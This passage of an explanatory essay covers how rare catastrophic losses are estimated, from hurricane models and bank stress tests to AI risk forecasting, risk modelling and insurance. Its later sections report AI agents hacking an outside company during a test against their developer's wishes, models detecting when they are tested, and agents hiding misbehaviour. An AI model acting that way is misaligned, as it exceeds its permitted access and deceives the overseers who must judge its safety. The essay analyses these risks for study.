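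A *catastrophe model* starts from the storms instead. The modeller uses weather records to work out how often hurricanes reach each stretch of coast, and how their strength, size, speed and direction vary. A computer then generates thousands of possible storms and calculates the wind speed at every insured address. Damage curves, based on engineering studies and past claims, convert the wind speed into repair costs for each type of building, and the insurance contracts determine how much of that cost the insurer pays. After simulating 10,000 years, the modeller ranks the yearly losses. The 100th largest is the loss with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in a year.

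In 1987 Karen Clark, an American risk modeller, founded a firm to sell such models, but few insurers relied on them. The costliest hurricane up to then, Hugo in 1989, had cost insurers about $4 billion, and a common estimate for the worst plausible hurricane was about $7 billion. On 24 August 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami. Within hours Clark's firm estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many in the industry thought absurdly high. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, and eleven insurers failed. Losses could have been much higher, since the strongest winds missed the centre of Miami.

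Insurers adopted the models widely after that, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission of experts to review those used for setting prices. But the estimate for Andrew had tested only part of the model. Clark's firm already knew where the hurricane had come ashore and how strong it was, so the result supported the damage calculation and the property data, but did not test the model's estimate of how often such storms occur.

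The frequency of severe hurricanes is harder to check, because simulating 10,000 years adds no observed storms to the weather record, which in 1992 covered little more than a century. A longer simulation reduces random noise but cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often severe hurricanes form. The models can also leave out a cause of damage. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the modelling firms' first estimates were mostly well below the eventual insured loss of about $40 billion, partly because the estimates left out the failure of the levees around New Orleans.

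### Prescribed stress in bank rules

Bank supervisors could not simulate markets from physical laws, so after the financial crisis they required banks to estimate losses as if a bad year had returned. Under the Basel Committee's 2009 revisions, a bank calculates a second figure, *stressed VaR*, by applying price moves from a 12-month period of severe stress to its current portfolio. For many banks, a suitable period would fall in 2007 and 2008. The bank multiplies stressed VaR by at least three, as it does ordinary VaR, and adds the result to its ordinary capital requirement.

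The portfolio used earlier to illustrate VaR had a one-day VaR of 1.7% and a capital requirement of 16% under the 1996 rules. If its one-day VaR calculated with prices from the stress year were 4%, the new charge would add 38 percentage points to that requirement. Under the old rule, a calm year could bring the requirement close to zero. This was the rule's main fault for ordinary shares and bonds, and the new charge corrects it.

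Stressed VaR still relies on the historical record. If supervisors had introduced it in 2006, banks would have had to choose an earlier crisis, such as that of 1987 or 1998. Prices from those years would have raised the capital required for shares, but banks could not have used them to estimate losses on a CDO of subprime mortgages, because nobody had traded one then.

The Committee's later rules, completed in 2019, replace VaR and stressed VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5%. Banks must calibrate it to the 12 months that were most severe for their portfolio, in a period going back at least to 2007. Like stressed VaR, it still relies on a past crisis, although banks must also assume that some positions would take up to 120 days to sell or hedge, instead of ten.

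These rules deal with missing prices more directly. A bank can include a price or rate in its model only if it has enough real observations, for example at least 24 in a year with no long gaps. A price or rate that fails is a *non-modellable risk factor*, and the bank must hold extra capital for it based on a stress scenario. The scenario must be at least as severe as the main calculation, but choosing it still requires judgement. UBS's top tranches might well have failed the test for enough observations, and the lack of data would then have increased the bank's capital requirement.

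In late 2026, large banks in the EU, the UK and the US were still calculating market-risk capital with VaR and stressed VaR. The EU had twice postponed the newer rules, most recently to January 2027. UK regulators had scheduled most of their version for the same month, and the rules for banks' own models for a year later. US regulators proposed their version in 2023, but banks strongly opposed it and it never took effect.

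### Stress tests compared with real crises

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also stress-test whole banking systems. In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann looked at 30 countries, more than a third of which had published such tests under an IMF programme between 2005 and mid-2007. The great majority of these tests had found the banks robust even in very severe scenarios.

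To test how well history works as a source of scenarios, they examined 43 banking crises in those countries since 1974. For each crisis, they fitted a simple model of economic growth using only data from before the crisis. They then found the quarter in which growth had fallen furthest below the model's forecast, and simulated a shock of that size one year before the crisis began. They counted the scenario as severe enough if the simulated fall in growth was at least as large as the real one.

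| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than the real fall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Starting before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| Starting in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

The scenarios were therefore least useful when the economy looked healthy, which is when a warning would have helped most. Only just over half of the crises followed weak or unstable growth. In many, the banks got into trouble first and growth collapsed afterwards, whereas in the usual stress test an economic downturn causes the banks' trouble.

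The sample contains only crises, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the same scenarios would have been harsher than necessary in other years. A real stress test may also use hundreds of equations, while this exercise uses a single variable. Alfaro and Drehmann doubt that more equations would help. The statistical relationships in their model broke down around the time of the crisis in 28 of the 43 cases, and a larger model has more relationships that can break down.

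They also doubt that a record as long as Haldane's would solve the problem, because economies change too much over centuries. Their example of an unimaginable scenario involves the gap between two interest rates, which shows how far banks trust one another. Before August 2007 the gap had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. No one would have found a tester's scenario of more than 3 points plausible, but the gap later went that high. They suggest that testers look beyond old data, starting with new products that are growing fast and businesses in which banks make unusually large profits. Mortgage CDOs would have met the first description in 2006, but so would many harmless products, so this approach gives a tester places to look but not a scenario.

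British pension funds provided a later test in September 2022. Many had invested through funds that borrowed to hold more government bonds, known as gilts, and that had to find more collateral when gilt prices fell. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, the 30-year gilt yield rose more than twice as much in four days as in any comparable period since 2000, according to the Bank of England. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank stepped in and bought £19.3 billion of them.

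After the 2022 rise in UK government bond yields, the Bank of England recommended that liability-driven investment funds be able to survive a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points. This is a much tougher standard than most funds had met before. But the Bank set it by adding a margin to the 2022 rise, so it is still based on the historical record, which now includes a worse event.

### Checking what replaces the missing data

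All these methods fill gaps in the record with a model or a judgement, and either can be wrong. A geologist may assume that every tsunami left sand, and an expert may give too little weight to an earthquake that nobody has seen. Nobody can wait for a 10,000-year event to check an estimate of it, but researchers can test parts of the calculation much sooner.

One test of these methods is to give the model only the data from before a known disaster, as Alfaro and Drehmann did, and see whether it produces something as severe. The modeller has to set the rules before looking at the disaster, which Sugino and colleagues could not do for the 2011 disaster. Another test is to compare two kinds of evidence that do not share the same weakness, such as GPS measurements of strain and the earthquake catalogue, whose disagreement off Miyagi in 2006 was a warning.

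Regulators can also test many estimates together. If 50 plants on different coasts each have a design height with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of being exceeded, a wave should exceed one of those heights about once every 20 years. Three such waves in a decade would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, long before the record at any single plant could show it. The plants must be far enough apart that one event is unlikely to affect several of them. In 2011 one earthquake sent high waves to four nuclear plants within an hour or so, and a regulator who counted them as four independent failures would have exaggerated the evidence.

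## Whether the lesson applies to AI risks with no loss history

Regulators can compare 50 coastal plants because tsunamis have struck many coasts, and economists can test a model against dozens of past banking crises. Nobody can do either for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), because none has happened. A catastrophe here means deaths on the scale of a major war or pandemic, or human extinction. Some writers on AI still draw on the older cases, as Carpenter and colleagues do when they apply the Lucretius problem to it. Their argument has four steps:

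1. A record without a catastrophe is weak evidence if it is short.
2. It is weaker still if conditions have changed in the meantime.
3. There are reasons apart from the record to think that larger losses are possible.
4. So the absence of past losses should not cap the estimate of future ones.

It does not follow that the risk is high. Someone who accepts every step of the argument can still put the chance at one in a million a year, but they need a better reason than the absence of past losses.

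The argument depends mostly on the claim that larger losses are possible. A new electric kettle that has been on sale for four years also has a short record without a catastrophe, and nobody prepares for one. Without an independent reason for concern, the argument would apply to any new product, and a planner could always imagine something worse.

### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so by December 2026 chatbots had been in wide use for about four years. The formula for a record with no events gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup>, or 53% a year. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of one in six a year. Hardly anyone believes either number, which shows how much people's estimates depend on things other than the record.

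Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 1% or 10%, and finds the two equally likely. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96% if the 1% figure is right and 66% if the 10% figure is right. After four such years, this person should lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 41%.

Counting chatbot conversations instead of years does not lower the upper bound on next year's risk. Users have had billions of conversations, so the bound per conversation is tiny, but next year will bring a huge number of conversations too. If use stays level, the bound for the year is again 53%. If people hold as many conversations next year as in the previous four years together, it rises to 95%. This calculation assumes that every conversation carries the same small, independent risk, which is more realistic for misuse by individuals than for the failure of one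 new model.

Counting deaths instead of years has a similar weakness. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far to give a very low probability of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, not the future AI that people are worried about.

### How much the models have changed

In November 2026 OpenAI published the *log-perplexity* of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research group that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to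 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Log-perplexity covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the change does not mean that AI in general began to improve seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic and published a falling curve for its Claude models too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training. The slow part of the line therefore understates how much the models were improving.

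The bend also has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

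Other measures give a mixed picture. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's own tests that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's data. METR researchers' hypothesis for this discrepancy is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

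AI models may also perform worse at work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should manage based on benchmarks with the length OpenAI and Google measured inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

The argument about short records holds without settling any of this, provided the models of 2027 will differ enough from those of 2023 to make the early quiet years a poor guide. Even gw and Naam describe models that are changing considerably. If only the months since February 2026 resemble what comes next, the record is ten months long and the upper bound is 97% a year. Developers may also get better at controlling their models, so an old record can overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

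### Looking for evidence outside the record

Planners who distrusted the tsunami record or the recent price record had other places to look.

| | Tsunamis at Fukushima | Bank losses | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger past event | Tsunami of 869 and older ones, known from sand | Earlier crashes, such as October 1987 | None |
| Mechanism | Plate motion builds up strain | Falling prices cause defaults and forced sales | Several proposed, none agreed |
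| Frequency | One very large tsunami every 800–1,100 years, from three sand layers | Above 1% for the fall in house prices, in Löffler's better model | Forecasters' opinions, which differ more than a hundredfold |

The closest parallel to AI is probably the top-rated mortgage tranches that UBS held. They had no history of losses either, but analysts could split the risk into how far house prices might fall and how many borrowers would then default, and they had evidence on both. Analysts can split the risk of an AI catastrophe similarly, into whether models acquire a dangerous ability, whether somebody misuses it or loses control of the model, and how much harm results. Researchers can test for the ability but have very little data on the rest.

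The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that this gap makes any probability estimate too unreliable for governments to act on. They begin with the problem of finding a reference class. Other people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

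Narayanan and Kapoor accept that theory can sometimes replace a record, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

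They also argue that a good track record cannot show that such a forecast is reliable. A forecaster who gives the true probability of every event, but never goes below 1%, overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule to show with 95% confidence that a forecaster who always gives the true probability is better. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The error affects only one event in a hundred and barely changes the score each time, because those events hardly ever happen.

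Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. They acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but leave these aside because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their estimates.

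This is a good argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it works equally well against treating the risk as negligible. A reader made this point in a comment under the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restrictions on AI were unnecessary. Their rule about who must justify an estimate concerns political legitimacy and cannot make the risk smaller. TEPCO also waited for better proof of the earthquake source. However, restricting AI would affect a great many people, while sealing a door at a power station affects almost nobody else. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and much the same reasoning supports putting a generator on a hill.

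### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor took their main example from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

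The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. A shared base rate, meaning the frequency of an event in an agreed reference class, might have given them a common starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that without one, most participants speculated about how AI might take over instead of using quantitative models.

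The four years since then cannot settle the disagreement, because both forecasts made it very likely that they would pass without such an event. If the experts' 3% is spread evenly over the period to 2100, the risk is about 0.04% a year, and the chance of four years without such an event is 99.8%. On the superforecasters' figure, the chance is 99.98%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of those were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

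| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters did so by more, and they also thought extinction much less likely. This does not show that their estimate of the risk was too low, because the four questions are about the same technology and one surprise could account for the errors on all of them. Over the full set of 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear link with their views on long-term risk.

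The participants did not underestimate technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. The results on AI weaken any low estimate of the risk that depended on powerful AI being far away, but they have little bearing on whether people could control it.

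The scoring also gave some support for relying on the historical record. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would also have scored very well on tsunamis at Fukushima in every year before the 2011 disaster.

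Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the published medians may become anchors. In a later tournament, forecasters might start from 3% or 0.38% and make small adjustments. Their estimates would then move closer together without any new evidence about AI.

### Capability tests, misbehaviour and near misses

By September 2026 the debate had more evidence to draw on, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now call for urgent action on cyberattacks by AI and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and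 recommend identifying particular risks and building defences against each.

They also defend what they call the *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that bad behaviour by AI agents will become obvious while the harm is still small. In the 2026 incidents the agents were far from causing serious damage and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. If the hypothesis is right, small AI incidents could give warning of larger ones, much as small impacts help astronomers estimate the frequency of large ones.

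The evidence for the hypothesis includes only incidents that somebody detected, so it cannot show how often agents misbehave and hide it successfully. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to get better at reasoning covertly. Losses can also jump without much warning, as they could in a mortgage CDO. Continuity seems more plausible for cyberattacks, which are frequent and which victims often notice, than for an engineered disease, where the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

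Researchers can test an AI system's capabilities before any incident occurs. In some ways these tests resemble the seismologists' moment budget, because both measure what could happen. But seismologists can turn a moment budget into an earthquake frequency because a fault has to release its strain somehow. Nothing forces anyone to use a dangerous AI capability, so researchers cannot turn a test score into a frequency in the same way.

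Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reach a similar view of the tests after a workshop with 22 experts. They regard benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, but not of how likely people are to use it or how much harm they would do. The experts also worried that models may detect when they are being tested. Records of real incidents can be incomplete, because developers may highlight their successes and leave out failures, and reports of cyberattacks often omit which AI tools the attacker used, or whether AI was involved at all. Nobody can list most of the ways in which a general-purpose AI system might fail, as engineers can for a nuclear plant.

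A near miss is stronger evidence than a test score in one respect, because part of the feared sequence has happened. The OpenAI incident showed that agents can break into outside systems against their developer's wishes. Many security specialists blamed missing safeguards rather than a new advance in AI's hacking ability. That is only partly reassuring, because a realistic plan has to allow for companies that neglect safeguards. The incident was still a long way from mass deaths, and the probability of each remaining step is unknown.

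For AI, the claim that larger losses are possible has some support, but much less than it had for tsunamis or bank losses. There is evidence that some of the necessary steps can happen, but none about how often the whole sequence would. This is enough to reject "it has never happened" as grounds for an estimate near zero, but not to justify 3% or any other figure. People disagree about how to treat such a risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* opposes classing such risks separately as "speculative" and giving them low priority. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available, but recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that do not require a probability.

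### Other technologies that people feared

A sceptic could object that AI does have a reference class: technologies that people once feared but that did not end the world. In the 1970s some biologists worried that bacteria with spliced genes might start epidemics. Later, some people thought a particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Neither happened, and the disasters people fear from AI may not happen either.

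The objection has some force, but such a list would have to be very long to give much reassurance. Suppose a historian finds 20 technologies that serious people expected to cause a global catastrophe, and none of them did. The 95% upper bound on the chance for the next one is 14%, and Laplace's rule gives 4.5%. Getting the bound below 1% would take about 300 technologies. Even distinguishing the experts' 3% from the superforecasters' 0.38% would take about 100, because the chance of seeing no catastrophe from 100 technologies is 5% if the experts are right and 68% if the superforecasters are.

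Drawing up the list fairly would also be hard. Nuclear weapons killed more than 100,000 people in 1945 and could still cause a global catastrophe, so it is unclear whether they count as a false alarm. Other technologies may have stayed safe because people feared them. The biologists paused some of their gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, so their safety record gives little reason to do without precautions.

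Estimating AI risk from past technologies also requires deciding which of them are similar enough to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal technologies even though both transformed society. Their own reasoning about reference classes implies that this comparison cannot justify a low probability of catastrophe, just as animal extinctions cannot justify a high one. It may still be useful for thinking about how people adapt to a new technology. Seismologists had a similar dispute over whether earthquakes elsewhere along the Japan Trench were evidence about Fukushima. They could at least measure whether the same plate was sinking in both places, but there is no agreed test of whether AI is similar enough to electricity.

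### Cases chosen with hindsight

Fukushima and the mortgage crisis are famous partly because the warnings came true. If experts issued 1,000 warnings of rare disasters and ten of the disasters happened, investigators would find an ignored warning each time, even though no disaster followed 99% of the warnings. The two cases therefore can't show how often warnings come true, or that warnings about AI probably will.

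The objection weakens the claim that short records miss large events much less. That claim follows from arithmetic and also holds in data that nobody selected for their disasters, such as Kagan and Jackson's comparison of 18 subduction zones. The banking evidence is weaker in this respect because Alfaro and Drehmann looked only at crises.

To judge how far to trust warnings about AI, an analyst would need predictions that people recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The 2022 tournament is a small start. Its next group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

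## How AI risks are estimated without loss data

Developers, insurers and regulators won't know until 2030 which forecasters were right, but they have to decide now whether to release a model, insure a company that uses it, or demand more safeguards.

The quickest method is to ask experts about a whole catastrophe at once. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If nobody added further safeguards, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing one by late 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. Of the 24 risks in the survey, they gave 18 a chance of at least 10%.

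The interval is narrow because it covers only the panel's average. A second panel of similar experts would probably give a similar figure, and both could be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. The threshold also combines very different events, so an expert who expected one huge financial loss could give the same answer as one who expected a million deaths. A Tokyo court once ordered TEPCO's former executives to pay $90 billion, which is close to the threshold.

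The 24 answers can't be added together because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than 70%.

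### Breaking a path to harm into steps

Engineers faced a similar lack of data when they estimated the risk of reactor meltdowns. For the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they broke an accident into smaller failures that were common enough to have been recorded, such as a stuck valve or a lost power supply, and combined their probabilities.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to set out the steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how much damage follows. They object that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at test scores, which should only be inputs to a risk model.

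If every step must succeed, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. An attack with six steps that each succeed 80% of the time works 26% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack works 53% of the time. The expected yearly loss is then:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about $101 million a year.

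*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It first estimates losses without AI, using past attacks and expert advice. It then examines how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks in two sets of hacking tests.

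A human panel worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang hacks into small businesses, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They asked each expert to make up to 50 estimates with lowest and highest plausible values, discuss them with the others, and then make them again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

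On the ransomware scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss are all 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower. In the published results, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

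The human estimates were also very uneven. A small share of very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the distribution. As with the tsunami hazard curves, an official who used the median would get a much lower number than one who used the average.

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The estimates fell partly because the simulated specialists gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Those ranges left out the high values, which lowered the average even where the specialists expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can see where they disagree. That is a reasonable use of the results, although the systems they treated as current are now more than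 a year old.

### What the step-by-step models leave out

The scenarios still depend on the historical record, because Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges that this could leave out new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with a self-spreading program. It defends the choice for a 12-month forecast because new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total in that time. This argument is reasonable for typical losses in one year but much weaker for the worst case.

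Risk modellers can allow for unlisted routes to harm by adding a standard "leak" term, the chance that the harm happens by some other route. The companion paper sets this term to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes had a combined chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and the unlisted ones 1 in 1,000, the model would capture only about a tenth of the risk.

For this reason, participants at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help a security team choose between two defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

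Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that writes good malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack needs AI for three hard steps, and analysts think there is a 10% chance that the system can manage each one. The chance that it can manage all three is 1 in 1,000 if the abilities are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all depend on one underlying skill. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each step conditional on the previous one and on the test score, but they leave out the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more attackers.

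Jackson and colleagues list several other problems. Attackers and defenders adapt to each other within days, but most models describe a single fixed attack. Adding detail can make a model look more precise even when the extra inputs are guesses. Using AI to simulate the experts is partly circular, because the AI is judging the danger of systems like itself.

Without past catastrophes, researchers cannot check a whole model, but they can test parts of it. In an *uplift study*, they give some novices an AI system, set them a hacking task, and measure how much better they do than novices without it. If a model assumes AI doubles novices' success rate and the study finds no difference, the modeller has to change that assumption. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. If the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a company can act on the ranking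 even when the total risk estimates differ widely.

None of this solves the problem of estimating extreme losses. The companion paper's ranges cover uncertainty about the average loss, but not how far a single attack could exceed it. The paper therefore says its totals are likely to be too low if a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

### Imagining disasters, then pricing them

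Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They propose *dark speculation*, a routine for identifying disasters in the last group.

In each round, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with named places, actors and a sequence of actions. A separate team of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates the catastrophe's yearly probability and the loss it would cause. The organisers add the result to the estimate for observed events and publish it. A good story includes a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The authorities might have intervened by watching for suspicious requests to the AI system or checking laboratories.

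The writers and underwriters work in separate teams because a person who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely. Underwriters who didn't write the story can give it a probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that an anxious group could overestimate a risk so badly that a regulator blocks a useful technology.

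They compare their method with an analyst who relies on observed events but casually notices a share π of the imagined risk. The analyst's estimate of yearly losses falls short by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the yearly frequency of the imagined event and ξ is its average loss. Suppose observed AI failures happen once every ten years and cost $1 billion each, an average of $100 million a year. The writers add a $50 billion disaster, and the underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 200, which adds $250 million to the yearly average. An analyst who notices only a fifth of the imagined risk estimates the average yearly loss at $150 million instead of $350 million, and its standard deviation at $1.6 billion instead of $3.5 billion.

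This result follows from the set-up, so it is not evidence that the method works. The formula measures the distance from the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If the true chance of the $50 billion disaster were 1 in 20,000, the correct total would be $102.5 million, and an analyst who had ignored the story would be much closer to it than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that these errors average zero. They have not tested the method on data, and suggest that the best test is to try it.

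The model also assumes that the average loss is finite and that events are independent. For war deaths, the fitted curve had an infinite average until Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths at the world's population. Attacks may not be independent, since they may come in bursts after somebody discovers a new weakness. The people who write the stories may favour dramatic or familiar disasters, and an analyst who has worked through many stories may wrongly conclude that few remain. Publishing the stories could help attackers, or help a hostile AI system choose an action that nobody had prepared for. Keeping them secret would make it harder for other experts to criticise them.

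### The terrorism exercise and the insurers

The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical disaster. In a 2024 exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137. The wind spreads the caesium about 10 km to the north-east across a quarter-circle. The estimates had to cover property damage, interrupted business and the medical costs of workers in the area.

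The zone covers about 79 square kilometres, and an insurer can look up every building and employer it covers there. No such attack has ever happened, so the exercise shows that a company can estimate a loss without a loss history. But the insurer has to estimate only the loss, not the probability of an attack, so the exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of dark speculation. For AI, even the loss is harder to estimate, because no map shows which customers depend on the same model.

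Insurers face a serious problem when many customers depend on the same AI model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the customers use one model and a single fault would hit them together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion in one year out of 100.

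Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. In late 2025, several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators to approve their own AI exclusions. AIG also filed for one, but said it had no plans to use it at that time. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

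Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs badly. An insurer can test such a tool and count its errors, so these policies suit frequent, limited failures much better than catastrophes.

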